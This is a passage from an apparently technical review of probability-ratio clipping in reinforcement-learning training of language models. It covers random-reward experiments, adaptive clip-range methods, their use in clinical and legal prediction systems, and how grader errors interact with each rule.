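If a coin flip decides each answer's reward, the reward is unrelated to whether the answer is correct, and the pushes up and down on each token's probability should cancel out on average. Any consistent change in the model must then have another cause, so random rewards are a useful way to look for effects of the clip itself.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. They attributed the gain from random rewards to clipping, which affects rare and common tokens differently and so amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. This model often reasons by writing code, which helps with maths. When Shao and colleagues disabled the clip, the gain was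 no longer reliable. Other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from random rewards.

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by training the same model repeatedly with and without the clip, which never acted on more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without the clip and sometimes declined with it, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Entropy fell in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones, as Park and colleagues' theory suggests. So clipping made the model more certain of its answers, but this did not account for the gains.

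By one calculation, the unclipped learning signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because, with random rewards, the larger signal points in a different direction each time and mostly cancels out, while a small correction that always points the same way can accumulate.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on random rewards without clipping rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. Chen and colleagues conclude that the clip's main role is to keep training stable.

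Mao and colleagues provide further evidence that the gains can occur without clipping. Some of the 55 runs in which no ratio left the clip range improved with random rewards. These runs did not come in pairs with the clip on and off, so we can't tell from them how much clipping contributes when it does act.

The starting model mattered much more. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. In another experiment, they replaced the maths questions with random tokens. A model that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% if the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23% without it. Random updates seem to have helped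 the model use skills it already had.

Some of the original gain may also reflect memorization. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the Qwen model improved steadily when trained on newly generated arithmetic with correct rewards, but improved little or not at all with random ones. Memorization can't explain all of the gain, since Mao and colleagues also saw gains on newly generated problems. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question.

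Across twelve later versions of OLMo 2, random rewards changed average accuracy by between −11.8 and +26.8 points. For anyone training with an unreliable grader, this spread matters more than the occasional success. Clipping could do little to limit the drops in accuracy because the probability ratios rarely left the clip range.

### What may carry over to medicine and law

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments on maths and code, where a program can check the answer. In these domains, a rare token may begin a better solution, and a wrong token only leads to a failed attempt. Conclusions about clinical and legal text are inferences from the arithmetic and those experiments.

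A narrow upper limit should slow the spread of rare fabrications. Suppose the model makes up a "penicillin allergy" 1% of the time and a careless grader rewards it. Within that batch, the incentive to raise this probability ends at 1.2% with $\varepsilon=0.2$, and at 11% with $\varepsilon=10$. But the same limit also slows the learning of rare true statements, such as an unusual diagnosis or an uncommon drug.

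A narrow clip range also doesn't protect against habitual errors. Suppose the model writes "no known drug allergies" 90% of the time, even when the record doesn't mention allergies. If the grader accepts the phrase, its probability can rise towards 100% at any of the settings discussed here. Once all eight summaries in a group contain the phrase, GRPO has no alternative to compare it with, so even a better grader can't correct the habit through that group.

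A model that predicts court judgments could develop a similar bias towards the usual outcome. If it gives "appeal dismissed" 90% and "appeal allowed" 10%, a batch that rewards "dismissed" can push that prediction close to certainty, while a batch that rewards "allowed" gives no incentive to raise it above 12%. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports a comparable pattern in reasoning tasks, where GRPO improved accuracy but also made the model more confident in its wrong answers. It attributes this partly to clipping, but also to the KL penalty and to giving every token in an answer the same advantage. Widening the upper limit might therefore reduce overconfidence without removing it. A developer would need to check the model's stated probabilities against actual outcomes, because accuracy doesn't measure overconfidence.

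## How can the clip range be fitted to each token, answer or prompt?

A training program can set a separate clip range for each token, answer or prompt to leave more room for the updates that seem most useful. It bases the range on information already available, such as the token's old probability or how many of the sampled answers were correct. Most of these rules widen the usual range and rarely narrow it, which makes training less conservative. On maths tests, they have mostly scored zero to four points higher than a fixed range with a raised upper limit. They all depend on a signal that can be wrong, and some allow the largest changes where the reward is least reliable.

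### The 2018 proposal

The idea of adapting the clip range is almost as old as PPO. Chen, Peng and Zhang (2018), in *An Adaptive Clipping Approach for Proximal Policy Optimization*, pointed out that states (game screens, for example) with large advantages are updated most strongly, so their ratios reach the edge of the clip range first and their gradients vanish, while states with small advantages keep receiving updates. After several passes over the same samples, training may have updated the least important states most often.

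Their method, PPO-λ, gives each state a target. Maximising the average advantage minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the old policy leads to

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A/\lambda}$$

The incentive to change each choice's probability starts proportional to the choice's advantage and shrinks to zero as the policy reaches the target. Draft B, the summary with the invented allergy, had an advantage of +0.15. With $\lambda=1$, the paper's starting value, its target ratio is about 1.16, ignoring the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, so the incentive to raise "penicillin" from 10% would end at 11.6% instead of 12%. Draft A's advantage of +1.04 gives a target ratio of 2.8, so the ordinary clip still takes effect at 12% for that draft.

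PPO-λ uses the same clip range for every state, despite the paper's title. It restricts updates in less important states but doesn't allow larger ones in important states, so it is more cautious than PPO when the evidence is weak. Its final score was higher than PPO's on all six Atari games and all four simulated control tasks, though Chen and colleagues call the advantage clear on only five games and two control tasks.

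### Ranges set by a token's probability

A fixed range leaves rare tokens very little room to rise. Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *DCPO*, set the range from the old probability instead. They started from the noise that probability ratios add when a program uses them as weights. A token's contribution to the extra variance is proportional to $(\rho-1)\pi_\theta$, so they limited that product, where the ordinary clip limits only $\rho-1$:

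$$|(\rho-1)\,\pi_\theta|\le\varepsilon$$

The new probability $\pi_\theta$ is the ratio times the old probability $p$. For a rising token, the condition becomes $p\,\rho(\rho-1)\le\varepsilon$, and solving this quadratic gives

$$\rho\;\le\;\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1+\frac{4\varepsilon}{p}}$$

When $p=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, $\sqrt{1+4\varepsilon/p}=\sqrt{81}=9$ and the ratio can reach 5. The token's probability can therefore rise from 1% to 5%, compared with 1.2% under the fixed clip. At an old probability of about 83%, both methods limit the ratio to 1.2, and above that neither limits a rise. DCPO also caps every ratio at 10, which affects only tokens with an old probability below about 0.2%.

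The lower limit uses $\varepsilon=0.16$. For tokens with a probability below 64%, the inequality holds however far that probability falls, so it sets no lower limit. The formula then contains the square root of a negative number, which Yang and colleagues replace with zero. The replacement gives a lower limit of 0.5, which doesn't follow from the argument about variance.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, begin with a limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence from the old policy and work out how far one token could move without exceeding it. The change that uses up the least KL scales all the other tokens in proportion, so the calculation needs only the token's old probability and its ratio. The two ends of the range are the solutions of

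$$p\ln\frac{1}{\rho}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\rho p}=\delta$$

The table shows where the incentive to change a token's probability ends within one batch. The program finds these points numerically, with $\delta$ set to 0.05, the value Li and colleagues recommend.

| Old probability | Fixed, $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 | DCPO | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.5% to 5% | 0.0025% to 7.8% |
| 10% | 8% to 12% | 5% to 20% | 3.1% to 22% |
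| 50% | 40% to 60% | 25% to 65% | 35% to 65% |
| 90% | 72% to no limit | 69% to no limit | 78% to 97% |

BandPO lets the probabilities of rare tokens change even more than DCPO does, especially downward, but it limits high-probability tokens more tightly than the fixed clip does.

BandPO doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within its KL limit, $\delta$. A policy within $\delta$ keeps every ratio inside its range, but ratios can also stay inside their ranges when the policy exceeds $\delta$. In the earlier "latex" example, the sampled word's ratio was 1, which BandPO also allows, yet the KL divergence was about 2.4, nearly fifty times the limit.

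Both papers compared their method with fixed ranges on maths problems. DCPO's average accuracy over 32 samples differed from DAPO's by +0.4, −0.4, +2.8 and +0.1 points on four Qwen models. DCPO also changes how advantages are computed and how the loss is averaged, so these differences don't isolate the effect of its clip. In a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter model, the clip alone did better than GRPO, DAPO and GSPO (which clips whole answers). Yang and colleagues show this result only as learning curves.

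BandPO changes only the clip. It beat GRPO with an upper clip setting of 0.28 by 0.8 to 3.1 points on four models. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the gain depended on $\delta$. The average score was 22.0 at $\delta=0.05$ but 20.4 at 0.03 and 20.3 at 0.10, slightly below the 20.5 of the fixed range. Li and colleagues found the best $\delta$ on the same benchmarks they used for the comparison.

On the same model, BandPO clipped about as large a share of tokens as ordinary GRPO did, but almost none of the clipped tokens were rare ones at the upper limit. With the fixed ranges, such tokens made up about a fifth of those clipped. BandPO also avoided entropy collapse, ending with an average entropy of about 0.2, compared with 0.02 for GRPO.

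### Ranges set by the spread of the ratios

A program can set the clip range by measuring how much the ratios vary, instead of deriving it from theory. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* shows that after a small step, the standard deviation of a token's ratio is roughly proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the ratios of rare tokens vary most. Rare tokens dominate the gradient when there are few updates per batch, because most of their ratios stay in range. As the number of updates grows, the clip removes more of these tokens and common tokens come to dominate. This could explain why one group, using two updates per batch, did well by restraining rare tokens, while another, using sixteen, did well by training only on the most uncertain positions.

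The paper's method, ACPO, sorts tokens into five bins by old probability. In each bin it measures the standard deviation of the ratios, $\sigma_b$, and sets

$$\varepsilon_b=0.2+3\sigma_b$$

A bin with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a range of 0.77 to 1.23, and one with 0.1 gets 0.5 to 1.5. As the policy moves away from the old one, the ratios spread out and the range widens, which is odd for a safeguard, until $\varepsilon_b$ reaches a cap of 3. If the ratios followed a normal distribution, fewer than three in a thousand would fall outside the range. ACPO therefore removes outliers but hardly limits the typical change.

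Any method that widens the clip range might gain simply because the range is wider. To check this, the paper trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with fixed ranges copied from ACPO's measurements. The table shows percentage scores on validation puzzles.

| Clip setting | 2 updates per batch | 16 updates per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits fixed at ACPO's average width | 72.55 | 74.16 |
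| Fixed, 0.2 below and 0.3 above | 73.27 | 74.38 |
| Upper limit fixed at ACPO's maximum width | 74.65 | 75.86 |
| ACPO | 75.74 | 76.27 |

With two updates per batch, ACPO beat the ordinary fixed range by 2.47 points, while raising only the upper limit of the fixed range gained 1.38 points. With sixteen updates, the gains were 1.89 and 1.48 points. Adaptation might account for the remaining 1.09 and 0.41 points. It may account for less, because ACPO also loosens the lower limit and the test included no fixed range as wide as ACPO's on both sides. The scores have no margins of error, so a difference of 0.41 could easily be noise.

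### Ranges set by the difficulty of the prompt

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* widens the clip range for a correct answer when few of the other answers to the same prompt are correct. A lone correct answer has the largest advantage, so its ratio rises fastest until it is clipped, and under a fixed range it reaches the limit first. Yet the model learns much more from this answer, which may be its only example of how to solve the problem, than from a seventh correct answer to an easy problem.

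The derivation reuses the 2018 target, this time for whole answers. The best ratio for an answer is proportional to $e^{A/\lambda}$, and when $A/\lambda$ is small this is close to $1+A/\lambda$. The ideal increase is therefore proportional to the advantage. With pass/fail rewards and no division by the standard deviation, a correct answer in a group of $k$ with $c$ correct has an advantage of $(k-c)/k$. The method, GAPO, turns this into an upper clip setting:

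$$\varepsilon(c)=\varepsilon_{\min}+(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\,\frac{k-c}{k-1}$$

A lone correct answer gets $\varepsilon_{\max}$, and the setting falls towards $\varepsilon_{\min}$ as more answers are correct. Incorrect answers keep a fixed lower limit.

The main version applies this to GSPO's ratio for a whole answer, with settings of 0.003 and 0.005 for one Qwen model. In a group of eight answers, the clip range is 0.005 for a lone correct answer and about 0.0033 for each correct answer when seven are correct. A 500-token answer can therefore become about 12 times as likely in the first case and about 5 times as likely in the second.

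The derivation supports the direction of the rule better than its exact widths. A proportional rule would make the clip range for the lone answer seven times as wide as for one of seven, while GAPO makes it about 1.5 times as wide. The derivation considers one prompt at a time and treats $\lambda$ as the same for every prompt, which the paper acknowledges is an approximation.

The comparison with GSPO is unusually informative because GSPO's fixed clip ranges match both ends of GAPO's. The table shows averages over six maths benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

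| Method and upper setting | Qwen, average accuracy | Qwen, solved at least once in 256 attempts | Llama, average accuracy | Llama, solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSPO, 0.003 | 36.8 | 76.2 | 22.7 | 56.5 |
| GSPO, 0.005 | 37.7 | 74.1 | 23.0 | 59.2 |
| GAPO, 0.003 to 0.005 | 37.9 | 76.3 | 24.1 | 63.4 |

GAPO did at least slightly better than both fixed ranges on every measure, so extra width alone doesn't explain the result. But the Qwen model's average accuracy was only 0.2 points higher with GAPO than with the wider fixed range. The gains were concentrated on hard problems. GAPO beat the wider range by 1.7 points on the 2024 AIME over repeated runs, a statistically significant difference, but did worse on the easier AMC competition. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, the Qwen model scored 22.2 with GAPO and 22.1 and 20.1 with the fixed ranges.

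In another test, training switched from GSPO to GAPO after 600 steps, when clipping was becoming frequent. The model then solved more problems in at least one attempt than it did when training continued with GSPO. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, so differences earlier in training can't explain this result.

### Ranges set by success, failure or the place of a mistake

Elastic Trust Regions (ETR) combines the advantage with the difficulty of the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, set

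$$\varepsilon=0.2+0.1\tanh(A)+0.1\times4s(1-s)$$

where $s$ is the share of answers to the prompt that are correct and $\tanh$ squeezes the advantage into the interval from −1 to 1. The last term is largest when half the answers are correct. In the earlier group of eight summaries with one failure, the successful summaries get 0.28 and the failed one gets about 0.145. The words in the failed summary lose their downward push at a ratio of 0.855 instead of 0.8, which gives its correct sentences slightly more protection, and the invented allergy too.

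This conflicts with part of the method's derivation, in which the ideal change is proportional to the size of the advantage, whatever its sign. By that reasoning, the failed summary should have the widest range in the group, because its advantage is the largest in size. It gets the narrowest because $\tanh$ keeps the minus sign. Zhang and colleagues justify this separately, as a way to keep training stable.

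On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average maths accuracy was 47.1% with a fixed clip range of 0.2, 48.7% with 0.28 and 51.5% with ETR. ETR also beat the fixed range of 0.28 by 3.6 and 1.2 points on two other models. However, ETR's range can reach about 0.38, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test a fixed range that wide. On GPQA-Main, a set of science questions unlike the training problems, two of the models scored higher with ETR than with ordinary GRPO, but the third scored 25.7% with ETR and 27.5% with GRPO.

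Error-Localized Policy Optimization (ELPO) varies the range within a single answer. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, designed it for models that solve problems in many steps with tools such as a code interpreter. It looks for the first irrecoverable step, the point in a failed attempt after which the model can no longer reach the right answer:

1. The program keeps the first half of the attempt and has the model write several new endings.
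2. If any ending succeeds, the mistake must come later, so the program searches the second half. If they all fail, it searches the first half.
3. It repeats this until one step remains. An attempt with 16 steps takes about four rounds.

ELPO loosens the lower clip limit for the first irrecoverable step and everything after it, so training can reduce the probability of those tokens further. Earlier steps keep the usual lower limit, and the upper limit doesn't change. In a preliminary experiment, Liang and colleagues edited one step in each of a set of failed attempts and let the model continue. Repairing the first irrecoverable step led to success in many more attempts than repairing a random error.

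The idea would suit a grader that fails any summary with an unsupported claim. No later sentence can undo an invented penicillin allergy, so a successful search would stop at the sentence that contains it. But the looser clipping would also apply to every correct sentence after it, such as one about a repeat kidney test. ELPO outperforms other methods on maths, science and programming, but it also gives different parts of an attempt different advantages, so these results don't show how much the clip contributes.

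### The rules disagree about which updates deserve room

The shared argument for these methods is that a fixed range wastes the most informative updates. Yet they disagree about which updates those are. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning*, set the upper limit from the average reward in a batch, $\mu$, and its standard deviation, $\sigma$:

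$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\min}+(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\tanh(\mu/\sigma)$$

They reason that high, consistent rewards are a reliable signal and justify larger updates. The table compares the upper setting for a correct answer under three of the rules, using the token version of GAPO. The values for the batch rule apply when every prompt in the batch has the same share of correct answers.

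| Correct answers out of 8 | GAPO | ETR | Batch rule, distance from minimum to maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 76% |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 99% |

GAPO allows the largest change when successes are rare, ETR when about half the answers succeed, and the batch rule when nearly all do. All three papers report better results than fixed clipping. They used different models and settings, so each rule might suit its own experiment, but the gains are weak evidence that any of the rules identifies the updates that matter most. Some of the gain may come from a wider clip range or from other changes. For example, Huang and colleagues also changed how the objective averages over tokens, so their 3.0-point gain over GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model includes the effect of that change.

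Few of these rules make an update more conservative than fixed clipping would. DCPO, ACPO, GAPO and ELPO never make the range narrower than the fixed one they start from. ETR narrows it only for failed answers, and in groups of eight only when six or seven answers succeed. BandPO's upper and lower limits are both tighter than fixed limits of 0.2 for tokens with a probability above about 75%.

Two experiments tested whether narrowing the clip range helps. Li and colleagues loosened BandPO's range for likely tokens to match the fixed range with the raised upper limit. Average accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points on all four models, which suggests that the tighter limits helped. The other experiment, with two updates per batch, narrowed ACPO's starting width for all tokens. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowered average accuracy from 40.4% to 39.3%, and reducing it to zero lowered accuracy to 38.4%.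 Tightening may therefore help where the model is already confident and do harm elsewhere. Both experiments measured accuracy on maths, so they don't show whether narrower ranges would preserve other skills.

### When the signal is wrong

A token's probability is a poor guide to whether it is true. If an inaccurate grader keeps rewarding a rare invented allergy, DCPO and BandPO let the allergy's probability grow much faster than a fixed clip range does. If that probability rose to the clip limit in every batch, it would go from 1% to above 50% in five batches, compared with 22 under the fixed range. The probability of rare true statements would also grow faster, so whether these rules help depends on how accurate the grader is.

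BandPO protects a model's confident mistakes as well as its confident knowledge. If the model writes "no known drug allergies" 90% of the time without support and a better grader starts to penalise it, BandPO ends the incentive to lower that probability at 78%, whereas the fixed clip would end it at 72%.

Numerical differences between the sampling and training programs can also spread the ratios, which would make ACPO widen the range in response to a technical fault.

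ELPO tries more new endings where the model's entropy is high after using a tool and fewer where the model seems sure. If a correct beginning leads to success only 10% of the time, four new endings will all fail in 66% of cases, and eight will all fail in 43%. On hard problems where the model seems confident, the search is therefore more likely to mark a correct step as the error, and training can then suppress that step more strongly.

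Errors in the reward are the most serious problem for medicine and law. Suppose a grader passes every good summary but also 5% of bad ones. More than 99% of the summaries that pass are good on an easy case, where the model writes a good summary 90% of the time, but only about 17% are on a hard case, where it does so 1% of the time. A lone pass in a group of eight is far more likely to come from a hard case, and GAPO gives it the widest clip range. GAPO's rule makes more sense for maths problems, where a program can compare the final answer with a known solution and false passes are much less common.

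The batch rule fails in a different way, by allowing larger updates when a grader approves almost everything. The average reward is then high and the spread is small, so the rule proceeds as if the feedback were reliable. But it measures only how much the scores agree with one another, and they also agree when the grader consistently misses the same mistake.

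## How has clipping been adapted for medical and legal models?

Two systems adapt the clip range to a medical or legal task. One uses hospital records to predict deaths, and widens the range for an answer when the model was uncertain about the answer's clinical terms. The other predicts criminal judgments, and widens the range for some tokens while narrowing it for others. A third system, which writes chest X-ray reports, keeps the clip range fixed and varies the KL penalty. Scores improved alongside each adaptation, but the adaptive clip's contribution is uncertain in the first system and small in the second. None of the three systems sets its limits according to how much harm a mistake would cause.

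### Hospital records: a wider range for uncertain answers

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs*, trained language models to read a patient's test results over several visits and predict whether the patient would die in hospital or be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The models break each case into smaller questions, such as whether there are signs of infection, then list the most important clinical features and give a probability.

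EAG-RL trains a language model in two stages. The model first learns to imitate good chains of reasoning that a search program has found. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for accurate probabilities and for agreeing with Concare, a smaller model designed for hospital records. The reward for agreement is higher when the features that the language model lists overlap more with those that Concare weights most heavily.

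The clip's upper setting depends on entropy. For each answer, the program averages the entropy at the tokens that name key clinical features. If $\bar H$ is this average, and $\bar H_{\min}$ and $\bar H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest averages among the answers for the same patient, the answer's upper setting is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.2+0.2\times\frac{\bar H-\bar H_{\min}}{\bar H_{\max}-\bar H_{\min}}$$

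The lower clipping setting stays at 0.2. Suppose the averages for one patient run from 0.3 to 0.9. In a rewarded answer with an average of 0.6, the upper setting is 0.3, so the incentive to raise a token's probability from 10% ends at 13%. This limit is 14% in the least certain answer and 12% in the most certain one.

The clipping setting in EAG-RL never falls below 0.2, so the method is never more conservative than a fixed range of 0.8 to 1.2. Overconfident answers get that ordinary range and all other answers get a wider one, although Fang and colleagues describe the rule as holding back overconfident answers.

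The formula also always spreads the clipping ranges from 0.2 to 0.4, however similar the answers are. If the averages ran only from 0.50 to 0.51, one answer would still get a clipping range twice as wide as another's. Entropy can also be high for harmless reasons, such as when a model splits probability between "low blood pressure" and "hypotension", which mean the same thing.

### What the 14.62% gain includes

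EAG-RL's main result is an average improvement of 14.62% over prompting the same models without training them. This figure reflects the combined effect of both training stages and both rewards, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the clip alone.

Other results come closer to isolating it. The table shows scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of hospital records, TJH from China and MIMIC-IV from the United States. AUROC is the percentage chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 50. AUPRC summarises the share of the model's warnings that are correct at different thresholds. Guessing would score about 8.5 on MIMIC-IV, where 17 of the 200 test patients died.

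| Training | TJH deaths, AUPRC | MIMIC-IV deaths, AUROC | MIMIC-IV deaths, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 77.60 | 69.33 | 17.90 |
| GRPO, prediction reward | 78.52 | 65.78 | 19.53 |
| DAPO, prediction reward | 77.88 | 73.93 | 19.71 |
| Adaptive clip, prediction reward | 76.64 | 75.58 | 20.32 |
| No adaptive clip, both rewards | 72.71 | 66.24 | 14.82 |
| Adaptive clip, both rewards (EAG-RL) | 82.95 | 77.21 | 23.99 |

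Removing the adaptive clip from the full system lowered scores by 9 to 11 points. Strangely, though, the version without it did worse than the model that had no reinforcement learning. With only the prediction reward, the adaptive clip scored 1.2 points below DAPO on TJH and 1.7 and 0.6 points above it on MIMIC-IV. So the large benefit appears only when the clip is combined with the reward for agreeing with Concare. Perhaps that reward is harmful without extra room to explore, or perhaps one training run went badly.

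The data are not enough to tell whether the difference between the versions is real. Fang and colleagues trained each version once and tested it on 200 patients. Their standard deviations, roughly 4 to 7 points, come from resampling the test patients, so they don't include variation between training runs. The reported training settings also omit the number of updates per batch. If there was only one, the clip never took effect and the whole difference is noise.

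EAG-RL's advantage over other methods is also less consistent than the Qwen results suggest. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its AUPRC for predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV was 12.51, below GRPO's 15.64 and the first stage's 13.16.

### Criminal judgments: a range for each token

*JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the clipping range in both directions. Its method, Juris Policy Optimization, trains a model to reason through a Chinese criminal case in four steps, starting with the facts and then predicting the statutory articles, the charge and the sentence. The model first learns this format from about 240,000 cases for which a larger model wrote the reasoning. Reinforcement learning on 9,691 cases then rewards correct predictions, complete steps and consistency between the steps.

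JPO gives each token an importance weight $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1. Half of it is the token's entropy, divided by the highest entropy in the answer. The other half is a consistency score for the step that contains the token:

- In the statutes step, the score is the probability of the cited articles given the facts, according to a simple statistical classifier.
- In the charge step, it measures how well the charge matches the cited articles, using a table built from the training cases.
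- In the sentence step, it measures how common the predicted sentence is for that charge.

Other tokens get the average of the three. The clip setting for a token is then

$$\varepsilon_t=\varepsilon\,\big[1\pm\delta\,(\lambda_t-\bar\lambda)\big]$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average importance in the answer and $\delta$ sets the strength of the adaptation. The sign is plus when the answer has a positive advantage and minus when it has a negative one.

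Kang and colleagues used $\varepsilon=0.2$ but give no value for $\delta$, so this example assumes 0.5. For a token whose importance is 0.4 above average, the adjusted $\varepsilon$ is $0.2\times(1+0.5\times0.4)=0.24$ in a rewarded answer and $0.2\times(1-0.5\times0.4)=0.16$ in a penalised one. The table shows the ratio at which clipping removes the incentive for further change.

| Token's importance | Rewarded answer, upper limit | Penalised answer, lower limit |
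|---|---|---|
| 0.4 above average | 1.24 | 0.84 |
| Average | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 below average | 1.16 | 0.76 |

If the important token started at 10%, the incentive to raise it would end at 12.4% and the incentive to lower it at 8.4%. Differences from the average cancel out within an answer, so the average setting stays at 0.2, and JPO moves room from some tokens to others without adding any. Its gains are easier to interpret than those of rules that mostly widen the range, because extra width can't explain them.

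JPO also multiplies each token's advantage by a factor of the same form, with a strength of 0.6, which works in the same direction as the clip. The important token's contribution to the update is then 1.24 times as large in a rewarded answer and 0.76 times as large in a penalised one. With four minibatches per batch, the factor affects all four updates, while the clip affects only the last three.

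The gentler treatment in penalised answers is meant to preserve legally important content when another part of the answer was wrong. But a consistent mistake can get the same high consistency score as correct content. Suppose a model treats a theft as fraud and cites the fraud article. The charge matches the article, so the charge step scores high, and its tokens are likely to get a narrower range and a weaker downward push than the rest of the answer. Confusion between neighbouring charges makes up 21.6% of the trained model's remaining errors, although the paper doesn't connect these errors to the weighting.

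The sentence score has a similar bias towards the usual outcome. If a court had good reason to impose an unusually short sentence, a model that predicted it correctly would get a low score for that step, and training would reinforce the prediction less.

### What JPO's clip contributes

Kang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with parts of the method removed. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall. The sentence score is 1 for an exact match and falls as the relative error grows. Consistency is the average of the three scores above.

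| Version | Articles, F1 | Charge, F1 | Sentence score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.391 | 0.622 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.454 | 0.678 |
| JPO | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 | 0.791 |
| JPO without adaptive clipping | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.522 | 0.773 |
| JPO without the KL penalty | 0.925 | 0.915 | 0.515 | 0.741 |
| JPO without the consistency reward | 0.918 | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.682 |

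Adaptive clipping adds 0.014 to the sentence score, about a tenth of the total gain from reinforcement learning. The consistency reward adds about four times as much. Even the KL penalty, with a coefficient of only 0.001, affects the sentence score and consistency more than adaptive clipping does.

The clip's effect is small but always in the same direction. Removing it lowered the sentence score by 0.010 to 0.014 for two models on three sets of test cases. Each model's three results come from a single round of training, so the six results are not independent. The paper lists a standard deviation of 0.015 for JPO's consistency score. If that is the spread between training runs, the clip's effect of 0.018 on consistency is barely larger than chance variation.

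Human ratings support the full system. Three legal experts judged whether each reasoning step was satisfactory in answers from three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model across 800 cases, without knowing which version had written which answer. They accepted the sentencing step in 70% of JPO's answers, compared with 47% before reinforcement learning and 28% before any legal training. For the statement of facts, the shares were 88%, 71% and 62%. The experts agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

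The experts' ratings are better evidence than the automatic consistency score, which measures almost the same thing that the model was rewarded for in training. But the experts didn't see a version of JPO with a fixed clip range, so their ratings can't show whether adaptive clipping improved the reasoning.

### Chest X-ray reports: a KL penalty for each answer

In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) kept the clip at DAPO's fixed range of 0.8 to 1.28 and adapted the other limit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to describe chest X-rays. The reward was BLEU-4, which counts the four-word sequences that a generated report shares with the radiologist's report. They kept the old policy fixed for 16 updates at a time, so the new policy could move far enough from it for the clip to take effect.

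The weight of the KL penalty depends on the answer's advantage and on how uncertain the reference model is along that answer. Let $h$ be this uncertainty, scaled so that it runs from 0 to 1 within a group of four reports. On the larger dataset, MIMIC-CXR, the penalty weight was

$$\beta=\begin{cases}0.10-0.05\,h & \text{if the advantage is positive}\\ 0.10+0.02\,h & \text{if the advantage is negative}\end{cases}$$

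The penalty for moving away from the reference model is therefore halved for a good report about which that model was uncertain. For a bad report, the penalty rises by at most a fifth, so the rule can lower the penalty more than it can raise it.

With the KL estimate that Guo and colleagues use, the penalty adds $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$ to the usual weight on a sampled token's gradient. When a token in a good report has become more likely than under the reference model, the penalty pulls its probability back down with a strength of at most $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore weakens this pull by at most 0.05, while the opposing advantage is around 1.

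The pull toward the reference model can be much stronger in a bad report. If a token has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, the penalty pushes it up with a strength of 0.9 at $\beta=0.10$ and 1.08 at $\beta=0.12$, enough to cancel an advantage of about −1. The heavier penalty helps suppress a bad report that has become more likely than it was under the reference model, but it also resists further suppression of one that training has made rare.

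REVA-PO's second change, which has no counterpart in clipping, is to return periodically to the best version of the model so far. The program scores the model on separate validation cases after each pass through the training data. Every three passes, it resets the current policy, the old policy and the reference model to the version with the best score so far. The reset discards recent training if it has made the reports worse.

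How well the reset works depends on the validation score, which is the sum of several measures of word overlap and a tenth of RadGraph F1. RadGraph F1 compares the clinical findings and their relationships in two reports. A gain of 0.10 in RadGraph F1 raises the score no more than a gain of 0.01 in BLEU-4, so the program mostly chooses the version whose wording is closest to the radiologists'.

### REVA-PO's results

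REVA-PO raised the best published BLEU-4 from 0.136 to 0.143 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.192 to 0.199 on the smaller IU-Xray dataset. RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR rose from 0.218 to 0.246. These comparisons involve different models, so it is more useful to compare REVA-PO with versions of itself that have parts removed. Precision and recall in the table are based on labels from CheXpert, a program that extracts 14 categories, such as pneumonia and fracture, from a report. Precision is the share of positive labels in the generated reports that also appear in the radiologists' reports.

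| Version | BLEU-4 | Precision | Recall | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.118 | 0.526 | 0.431 | 0.220 |
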